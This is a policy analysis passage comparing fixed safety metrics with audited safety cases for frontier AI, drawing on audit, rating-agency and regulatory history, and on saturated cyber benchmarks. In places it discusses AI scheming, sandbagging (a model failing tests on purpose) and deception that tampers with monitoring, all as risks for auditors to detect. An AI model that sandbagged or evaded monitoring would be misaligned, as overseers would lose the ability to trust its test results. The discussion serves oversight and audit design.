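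Zhu wants the law to require developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. California's SB 53 requires only a justification for a material change, and the EU code calls for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A general summary can satisfy either. A full list would let outsiders see each change that weakens a commitment, but they would still need evidence about the model and the tests to judge whether the change was justified. Most of that evidence stays inside the company unless an auditor can demand it.

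## Can an outside auditor judge a developer's justification?

An outside auditor can find serious gaps in a developer's argument that its model is safe, sometimes from public documents alone. Confirming that the argument is right requires much deeper access, which few auditors have, and an agreed standard for what is safe enough, which mostly doesn't exist. Checking that a developer kept its promises is far easier but reveals little if the promises are weak.

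### What each kind of audit can conclude

A compliance audit mostly consists of checking records to see whether the developer did what it promised. Two competent auditors should reach the same answer, and they can state it firmly.

To assess whether the justification is adequate, an auditor has to know how the model could cause harm, whether the developer's test would detect the danger and whether its threshold is sensible. Two competent auditors could disagree on all of this. They also have few legal standards to apply, because most existing rules, as Brundage and colleagues point out, require companies to have safety policies but specify little about their content. An auditor can usually conclude, at most, that it found no serious reason to doubt the developer's case, given certain assumptions.

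A developer can therefore pass a compliance audit with a weak framework. Suppose the developer promises to "test for biological risk before major releases", to "consider" the results and to add safeguards "where appropriate". Two days before a launch, its staff run an easy test, discuss the score for twenty minutes and decide that no safeguards are appropriate. The auditor sees a test report and meeting minutes, and reports full compliance. Meanwhile, a rival promises to run a demanding test four weeks before release, runs it a week late and fails its audit. Developers have a reason to promise less if customers or regulators look only at the verdict.

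### How a safety case works

A safety case gives the auditor something more definite to examine. It starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular use. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones and explains why it follows if they are true. Evidence, such as test results, supports each smaller claim. The developer should then list the doubts that would defeat the case, known as "defeaters", and either answer each one or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases have become prominent in the safety policies of leading AI developers.

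Suppose a developer says its new model can't break into a well-defended company network without an expert's help. The table shows a very short safety case for this claim and the questions an auditor should ask.

| Part | What the developer writes | Where the auditor should press |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The released model cannot break into a well-defended network without an expert's help | Does this cover tools that customers can connect to the model? Does it still hold after an update? |
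| Argument | An attacker must get in and then move around unnoticed, and the model cannot do the second | Could an attacker do serious damage without staying hidden? |
| Evidence | The model failed all 20 attempts on a simulated network | Did the testers give it as much time and help as a real attacker would? |
| Doubt | The model may have failed on purpose | What did the developer do to rule this out? |

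The 20 failures are weaker evidence than they look. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in 5% of them would fail 20 times in a row about 36% of the time. An attacker who let it try 100 times would almost certainly get in. The developer would need about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%.

An auditor should test a developer's argument before spending weeks on the evidence, because more evidence can't fix a bad argument. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe because it failed to hide its actions in 300 tests. If an attacker can wreck the network in five minutes without hiding, those failures don't show that the model is safe.

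### An outside review of a real safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a public safety case for Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It reasoned that the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and cited tests to show that the model lacked at least one of these.

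The reviewers' most damaging objection was to an assumption in Google DeepMind's argument, that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm. They cited a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. This took no stealth, only access to a system that could send out updates. The crash shows that one change can get past normal controls and do enormous damage, though it was an accident and so doesn't show that a saboteur would succeed. The reviewers' other example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss was less than half their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

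They also judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in real use. The company had not ruled out sandbagging, and it had not said whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

Six people did this review in about four person-months, with little help from Google DeepMind. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it only as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision. Some of the missing information may exist inside the company. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit. A vaguer one would have given them less to criticise, so a regulator should not treat the number of flaws a reviewer finds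 as a measure of how unsafe a model is.

### The Nimrod and the search for support

The main criticism of safety cases is that their writers set out to show that a system is safe, so they look for supporting evidence, and reviewers who start from the safety case tend to do the same. Critics often cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts that fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe.

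The aircraft had a safety case, finished about 18 months earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), describes how BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. They spent nearly four years and more than £400,000 on it, according to the passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Yet they missed the fire risk. According to the report, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because Nimrods had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a "tick-box" exercise.

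The volume of documentation may have made the error harder to see. *DesCert* (2022), a study of how to design systems for certification, argues that no evaluator has the resources to find every flaw in a very complex safety case. It adds that the Nimrod's safety case distracted from the simple requirement to keep fuel away from anything that could ignite it. An AI auditor who receives a thousand pages of test results could make the same mistake by checking every page without first asking how the model could do the most harm.

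But Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the Nimrod, so the accident is evidence against careless safety cases more than against the method. It is also only one accident, and *Ethical Assurance* (2021) points out that it is hard to get statistically meaningful data on whether safety cases make systems safer.

Defenders of safety cases want to build the search for doubts into the method. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires the people writing a safety case to look systematically for these doubts, called defeaters, and record their response to each. It also recommends a "counter-case" arguing that the main claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent outside reviewers a good defence against bias, but note that such reviewers are usually involved only occasionally and near the end.

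The review of Google DeepMind's safety case used this method. Each reviewer wrote down concerns alone before the group discussed them, and the team then developed three counter-cases. The review found real problems, but it was not an independent test of the method because Bloomfield took part. The method still depends on people who want to find a flaw. Engineers who believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" could have written a weak counter-case as easily as they wrote the safety case, so an outsider should write the counter-case.

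### How much an auditor needs to see

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, mostly from outside, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000 to $600,000 |
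| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Several systems, partly from inside; internal records; staff | Problems in areas it did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, decisions and relevant staff, with constant monitoring | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

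They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with enough investment, and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027. They count the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models among the first AAL-1 audits.

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. It can report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but it can't rule out that a better tester would have found such a sign. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests, interviews staff and checks that the model it examined is the one on sale.

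Auditors can also have different levels of access to the model itself. An auditor with "black-box" access can only send requests and read the answers. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of how the model reached them, and "white-box" access includes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Auditors also need a version without safeguards, because a filter can hide a dangerous ability that a criminal might later unlock. The company should not be able to watch the tests. If it refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

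The proposal covers whole companies because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the danger. A developer may have a well-protected public chatbot while its own staff use a more capable version with fewer restrictions. Or the company may connect a model to new tools a month after the auditor approves it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

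### What financial audit's record suggests

Brundage and colleagues find financial audit partly encouraging because it shows that outsiders can examine very sensitive information under common professional standards, and that auditors can separate error from fraud. But the public often believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Auditors also have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, and detailed procedures can turn into box-ticking. AI auditors should therefore either say openly that they did not look for deception or have the deep access needed to find it.

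The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, in June 2020 supports that last lesson. The company had admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist, although the accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for years. Checking whether money is in a bank account is much simpler than judging whether an AI model is dangerous, yet the auditors got it wrong. Brundage and colleagues use Wirecard to illustrate what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients. EY as a whole is a poor example of this, because it is one of the world's four largest accounting firms and has many other clients. A more useful lesson for AI may be that an auditor should get important evidence from somewhere other than the company, for example by running the tests itself.

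Wirecard is an extreme case, but regulators also check ordinary audits. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, inspects a selection of audits each year and counts those in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The table combines figures from the PCAOB and Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (2025). The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

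| Year of inspection | Deficient audits, Big Four | Deficient audits, all inspected firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | 29% |
| 2021 | 16% | 34% |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 39% |

The Big Four's deficiency rate fell to 8% in the 2025 inspections (Ho and Flook, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, 2026). Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, still had rates in the 30s (Going Concern, *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*). The rate for audits of brokerage firms, which the PCAOB reports separately, was 66% (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

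A deficient audit is one that the auditor signed without enough evidence. The company's accounts aren't necessarily wrong, according to the PCAOB's 2026 report on Deloitte. In 2022 and 2023, about a quarter of the inspected audits by the largest firms were deficient. Those firms had detailed standards, long experience and the knowledge that their work might be inspected, all of which AI auditors have less of.

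The sudden improvement in 2025 is hard to interpret. At EY, the number of deficient audits fell from 18 of 64 to three of 64, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's overall improvement at one in 14,000. The firms may have become much better. But the government had also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and the post suggests that the regulator has become more lenient. The post describes this as speculation, and outsiders can't check it because the inspection process is confidential.

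Brundage and colleagues want a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect AI auditors. The PCAOB's record suggests that such a body should publish enough about its methods for outsiders to tell whether improved inspection results come from better audits or easier inspections.

### Effective challenge

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) gives a useful description of what a good reviewer does. It tells banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. In general, people who built a model, use it or have a stake in the result should not check it.

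Influence is the easiest of these to overlook. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had the expertise and no obvious reason to please the company, but they could not make it change anything. An AI auditor whose report goes only to the developer's safety team may be in much the same position.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance with the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new text keeps effective challenge, which still calls for expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes, but drops the expectation that banks review every model at least once a year. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

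The new guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators have promised a separate request for information on banks' use of AI, according to Davis Polk's *Visual memo*. An AI regulator can borrow the idea of effective challenge, but bank supervisors have not yet worked out how to apply it to generative AI or AI agents.

### Who could do the work in 2026?

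In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. They named about a dozen private groups, most of which specialise in certain risks or methods. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, and its American counterpart, CAISI, had substantially fewer.

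That may be enough for basic reviews. Suppose five developers each release two models a year, and each model needs a safety case for each of the four risks in the EU's code. One team took four person-months to review Google DeepMind's safety case. At that rate, the 40 reviews would occupy about 13 full-time people. But the team worked from published documents and did not rerun any tests. Brundage and colleagues also expect the field could cover most developers at the lower assurance levels, but not at the highest.

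*LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes reviewing safety arguments by hand as labour-intensive and very slow, and calls for partly automating it. AI could help small teams check more documents, but an AI reviewer built on the model under review might overlook the same problems as that model.

Limited access constrains outside auditors more than staff numbers do. Most outside evaluators had only the access ordinary customers had, and those who saw a model before release rarely got it more than a few weeks ahead. Some faced strict limits on the number of requests they could send, or found that the developer had changed the model during a test. Better access can make a large difference. In October 2026, METR, which had extensive access, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

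Adding assessors and improving their access will achieve little if the law defines their task too narrowly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. To avoid the same result, a frontier AI law would have to let assessors examine risks that the developer left out of its own framework.

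## Which approach is easier for industry to capture?

Audited justifications are easier to capture because someone has to judge them every time a developer releases a model. Developers can influence a fixed metric mainly when officials write or revise it. But a fixed metric gives little protection if the developer chooses and pays the person who measures it.

### How companies gain influence

The most visible way for industry to capture a fixed metric is to lobby over the text of the rule. A developer whose model scores 62% on a biology test might persuade officials to set the limit at 65% instead of 60%. It needs to win only once, and every other developer gets the same benefit, so the whole industry has a reason to lobby together. But the dispute often takes place in public, and opponents know when to object.

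Companies also gain influence because officials depend on them for information and expertise. A regulator may not know how to test a new model properly unless the developer explains it, and may come to see the problem as the developer does, even without pressure. Officials setting a metric can spend months consulting rival companies and academics, whereas those judging a developer's safety case get most of their information from that developer, and the release date may be days away.

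A company that chooses and pays its own assessor has more direct influence over the assessment. An auditor that rejects a client's argument may lose the client, and other potential clients will notice.

If five developers each release two models a year, an auditor or supervisor has to make 40 judgments in four years, and companies could try to influence each one. A metric that officials revise every year gives companies four chances to lobby in the same period, but each chance matters more because one change affects about ten models. Revising the tests more often to keep them accurate also gives lobbyists more chances.

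### One bank, two supervisors

American banking offers a rare chance to see whether supervisors apply the same rules in the same way. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, with an exam every 12 or 18 months. The law fixes the schedule, so a bank can't pick the friendlier examiner. Both examiners use the same rating scale, from 1 (best) to 5.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared these ratings from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and 45% of the upgrades. They were stricter on all six parts of the rating, and the gap was widest for the quality of management, which probably leaves the most room for discretion. The gap also appeared in the rating for capital, so using numbers did not remove it.

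The difference in leniency between federal and state supervisors seems to have affected banks. Banks reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios during federal turns. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, although a weak local economy could cause both the leniency and the failures. Taking turns also made supervision more lenient than it was under the earlier system, in which both supervisors oversaw a bank at once. If an AI regulator rotated assessors, a lenient one could likewise undo some of a strict one's work.

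Whether this is capture depends on why the state examiners were lenient. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the leniency to concern for the local economy and to a shortage of money and skilled staff. They found no support for the "revolving door" explanation, in which officials go easy on banks that might later hire them. An earlier version of their paper did include capture by industry among the explanations. A state official who spares a bank to protect local jobs may sincerely be serving the public, but the bank still benefits. A national government that relies on its AI companies for economic growth could be lenient for the same reason.

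American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports an objection that the study was biased because two of its four authors worked in the Federal Reserve System. But the ratings are confidential, so outsiders could not have done the study alone.

### Better grades than the model gave

Credit rating agencies show what can happen when an assessor is allowed to overrule its own metric. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans and other debts into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold them in slices, with investors in the safest slice paid first. A rating agency's model calculated how much of each CDO deserved the top rating, AAA, and the agency's staff could then adjust the result.

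Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) that one of the three big credit rating agencies had rated between 1997 and 2007. In 84% of cases, the agency gave AAA to a larger share of the CDO than its own model did. On average, the agency's adjustments added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. The CDOs with the weakest model results gained the most. In the lowest fifth, the AAA share was 42.6% under the model and 69.4% in the agency's rating, while the highest fifth got almost no adjustment.

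The staff's adjustments do not seem to reflect good judgment about factors the model left out. Neither the experience of a CDO's managers nor protections such as insurance accounted for them. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades by July 2009, so the model's unadjusted results would have been a better guide.

A fixed number did not restrain the agency either. It set its own limit on the default probability of an AAA slice, yet only 1.4% of the AAA slices issued before April 2007 met it. Most met only the limit for the next grade down. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its limits, it would have rated the AAA slices BBB on average, several grades lower. An AI developer's 70% threshold would be equally useless if the assessor could treat 75% as close enough.

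The study doesn't prove that the agency was trying to please its clients. The US Securities and Exchange Commission examined more than two million emails, and the evidence of mishandling consisted mainly of a few embarrassing ones. But a bank that disliked a rating could pay a small fee to end the contract and go to another agency. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that agencies raised their ratings when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Competing AI assessors could face the same pressure even if they are all honest.

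### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest experiment on auditor independence comes from outside finance. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire an auditor to measure their pollution. Auditors often charged less than it would have cost to take the readings, so some probably never took them. This happened even though the state certified auditors, could strike off any that filed false reports, and did not let a factory keep the same firm for more than three years in a row.

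*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run with the state regulator in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible factories for a new audit system. These factories had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of the work. An independent team repeated some of the measurements on unannounced visits, and auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of being repeated. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

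Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The reform made such false reports 80% less likely. Factories under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

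Gujarat's regulator set the metrics and the limits, but factories evaded the limits by paying for the measurements. So a prescribed AI test could fail in the same way if the developer hires the tester.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each one contributed. It also doesn't show that the same reform would work for an adequacy assessment. A second team can measure a factory's smoke again a few weeks later and show that the first reading was wrong, but if two assessors disagree about whether a 70% threshold is sensible, that doesn't necessarily mean either has lied.

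### Northern Rock

A regulator can also fail to challenge a company that pays it nothing extra and asks for no favours. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, depended heavily on borrowing from financial markets. In September 2007 it needed emergency support from the Bank of England, and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Its supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), favoured principles over detailed rules.

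Eighteen months earlier, an FSA panel had decided that Northern Rock needed only the lightest supervision and extended the time between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The FSA's internal auditors later found many more faults, according to Moore's *The blame game* (2008). Supervisors held eight meetings with the bank from January 2005 to August 2007, five of them on one day and two by telephone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43, apparently in 2007 alone. Until February 2007, the teams supervising Northern Rock dealt mainly with insurance companies. The FSA did not require supervisors to give the review panel a detailed financial analysis, so the panel could not see how unusual the bank's funding was.

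The FSA blamed the way its staff had applied the system, not the system itself. Its board reaffirmed its support for principles and argued that better supervision might not have saved the bank, in a statement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Moves to Enhance Supervision*. The FSA had an obvious interest in both conclusions. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* held the bank's directors mainly responsible but also found that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty".

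The FSA watched other large banks more closely under the same principles, which suggests that thin staffing was the more immediate problem, but deference made the problem worse. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, later said that the regulator had not seen questioning a firm's overall business strategy as its job, according to Central Banking's *FSA's Sants heralds "supervisory revolution"*. More staff with that attitude might have held more meetings without challenging the bank's dependence on the markets.

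By March 2009, Sants had also become less confident in principles. Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* quotes him saying that principles do "not work with individuals who have no principles". He planned to hire 280 more staff to increase the FSA's supervisory capacity by 30%, and wanted them to judge managers' decisions directly. None of these accounts shows that Northern Rock lobbied for its light treatment. A principles-based AI regulator could be just as passive if it had too few specialists, or if they thought they shouldn't question a developer's choice of tests.

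A fixed metric would have needed less initiative. If the FSA had required every review to include a standard measure of how much a bank relied on market funding, the panel would at least have seen the number.

### What AI companies ask for

AI companies can influence a fixed metric long before a regulator adopts it. In Europe, the committee that writes the harmonised standard for the AI Act will largely decide what counts as adequate testing. It will need people who have tested frontier models, many of whom work for developers. Universities and small charities often can't afford to send staff to years of meetings, as large companies can. Paying independent experts to attend and publishing each member's employer would help limit the companies' influence.

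In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI would work with the companies it evaluates to develop methods that are still missing, such as a way to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks, possibly before the federal tests were ready.

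The blueprint calls for institutions that keep updating their standards. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such a body is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical knowledge. It recommends the usual safeguards for binding federal rules, including public comment and a stated reason for each change. These safeguards make influence easier to see, but companies have the most reason to comment, as banks do on the Federal Reserve's stress test.

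OpenAI went further in September, when it supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits of the largest developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) describes this as the company's first support for such a federal requirement.

OpenAI may think these rules are sound. A company that wants to take precautions has good reason to want its rivals legally required to take them too. The blueprint also rejects blanket protection from lawsuits over severe harm, which a company interested only in political cover would be unlikely to do. Developers also don't all want the same rules. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests.

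Because motives are hard to establish, legislators should ask instead whether a provision could stop a company from doing something it wants to do. A mandatory test that can't delay a release does poorly by this measure, even if its results are useful to the public. They should also ask who can afford to comply, because expensive audits can protect large companies from small competitors. This is less of a concern with the FRONTIER Act, which reserves its most demanding assessments for very large developers.

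### Evaluators and their friends

The people who test frontier models often know the people who build them. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Much of the criticism concerns METR, which investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A former Anthropic employee has also moved to METR.

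METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and people who have worked for developers are well suited to testing models.

The evidence that payment influences evaluators is much stronger than the evidence that personal ties do. Gujarat's auditors changed their reports when the way they were hired and paid changed, while the American banking study found no sign that revolving doors made supervisors lenient. Banning everyone who has worked for an AI company could therefore remove much of the available expertise for an uncertain benefit. Requiring evaluators to disclose their ties and keeping them off cases that involve a spouse or recent employer would preserve more of that expertise. An evaluator that refuses developers' money still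 isn't fully independent if it needs their permission to test their models.

### Who should assign the auditor?

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal body accredit AI auditors and assign them to developers. Fees from companies that opt in would fund the work. The table compares the main recommendations with the reform in Gujarat.

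| Feature | Gujarat reform | Proposed clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random assignment, which the factory had to accept | Assignment by a neutral body |
| Payment | Flat fee from a central fund | Industry fees, which companies opt in to |
| Repeat measurements | 20% chance for each reading | Not among the main recommendations |
| Pay for accuracy | From the second year | Not among the main recommendations |

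The clearinghouse would address the main conflict of interest, since developers could no longer pick lenient auditors. Its accreditation scheme is less reassuring, because Gujarat also certified its auditors under the old system. The voluntary fees are another weakness if a developer can stop paying when it dislikes its assigned auditor. Factories in the Gujarat reform could not opt out, and a factory that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity.

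Repeat checks would be affordable. If frontier developers needed 40 safety-case reviews a year, having a second team repeat one in five at the pace of the Google DeepMind review would take fewer than three full-time people. The second team should not see the first team's verdict. Bonuses for accuracy should depend on verifiable facts, such as whether a reported score was correct or whether the auditor left out an important test. Basing them on agreement with other auditors would reward copying.

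A random draw would also be harder to organise than in Gujarat, because many AI assessors specialise in one risk and only two or three may be qualified to judge a particular biology test. The clearinghouse's officials would then have considerable discretion, and a company that influenced them could affect every audit it received. The Federation of American Scientists itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. Publishing the list of qualified auditors before each draw, with the reasons for any exclusion, would make it harder for officials to secretly favour a developer.

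## Which approach copes better with capabilities nobody foresaw?

Developers who choose their own tests can replace an outdated one faster than most regulators can, though a government with its own testers can come close. This speed helps when models outgrow the tests for known abilities, such as hacking. But a model may also do something for which no test exists, and neither approach reliably finds a danger that nobody is looking for.

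### How a hacking test wore out

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, August 2024) collected 40 tasks from "capture-the-flag" competitions, in which teams break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. The hardest task had taken the fastest human team almost 25 hours. The best of eight AI models solved 17.5% of the tasks, and without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. The researchers meant the benchmark to "remain relevant for years to come", but it lasted about 18 months.

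| Date of release or test | Model | Cybench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 100% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not reported |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 declared the benchmark saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Some of the rise in scores since 2024 comes from better testing. The original researchers gave each model one attempt of at most 15 steps, while Anthropic used its own tools, left out a few tasks and corrected some grading errors before the April result.

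Harder tests became too easy as well. CyberGym measures whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software. Mythos Preview scored 83% on it in April, and by September Anthropic had retired it as saturated. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

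The harm a saturated test does depends on what it measures. Suppose a 2024 law had required extra safeguards for any model that solved half of Cybench. By April 2026 the law would still have covered Mythos Preview, but it would have required the same safeguards for much weaker models. A rule based on a saturated test of dangerous ability therefore errs towards caution. If the test instead measures whether models refuse harmful requests, the rule errs towards leniency, because every model passes and the regulator can no longer tell which are easier to misuse.

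When a developer's own test can no longer rule out a capability, the developer can fall back on judgment, as Anthropic did with a set of AI research tasks. It had treated a score below 0.6 as evidence that a model could not replace an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. Anthropic then surveyed 16 employees, and 11 thought the model was unlikely to be able to replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. The company followed up with the other five and concluded that they had misread the question or were less confident on reflection. It doesn't report following up with the 11 whose answers were reassuring.

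Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complained that Anthropic was proceeding "on the basis of vibes". But Anthropic had said that a score above 0.6 would only call for closer scrutiny, and it prepared a sabotage risk report to the higher level's standard anyway. A fixed limit would have automatically imposed the higher level's requirements because of a margin of 0.012 on a test that Anthropic no longer trusted.

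### How fast can a regulator catch up?

The usual ways of changing technical rules are far too slow for this.

| Change | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lease accounting reform | 2006, standard setter takes it up | 2019, listed companies apply it | 13 years |
| Final Basel III package | December 2017, agreement | January 2025, EU begins to apply it | 7 years |
| EU standards for high-risk AI | May 2023, Commission requests them | Unfinished at the end of 2025 | Over 2½ years |
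| Anthropic's most capable model | 9 June 2026, Mythos 5 | 1 September 2026, Mythos 5.1 | 12 weeks |

OpenAI moved at a similar pace. It announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and by 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute had published test results for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If a new model arrived every 12 weeks, a test that took as long to revise as the lease standard would have to stay useful for more than 50 models between revisions.

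But the comparison is unfair to regulators in one respect. The lease reform changed the accounts of thousands of companies, and Basel III needed agreement between many countries, whereas a government laboratory that wants a harder test can simply build one.

The AI Security Institute introduced replacement tests after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small company's network in April 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the hardest replacement, a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. Experts spent five months on it, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The quickest run took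 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

These results overstate the danger to a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security staff were defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test was still useful because it exposed a large jump between two generations of model. It will be much less useful for the next generation, since no model can do better than succeed every time.

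Regulators therefore need to start on the next test before the current one fails, and forecasts of when it will fail are poor. The institute tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled about every eight months, and it later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder. A test with tasks ten times as long as current models can handle would stay useful for about 27 months at the slower rate and 16 at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

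### Did anyone foresee Mythos?

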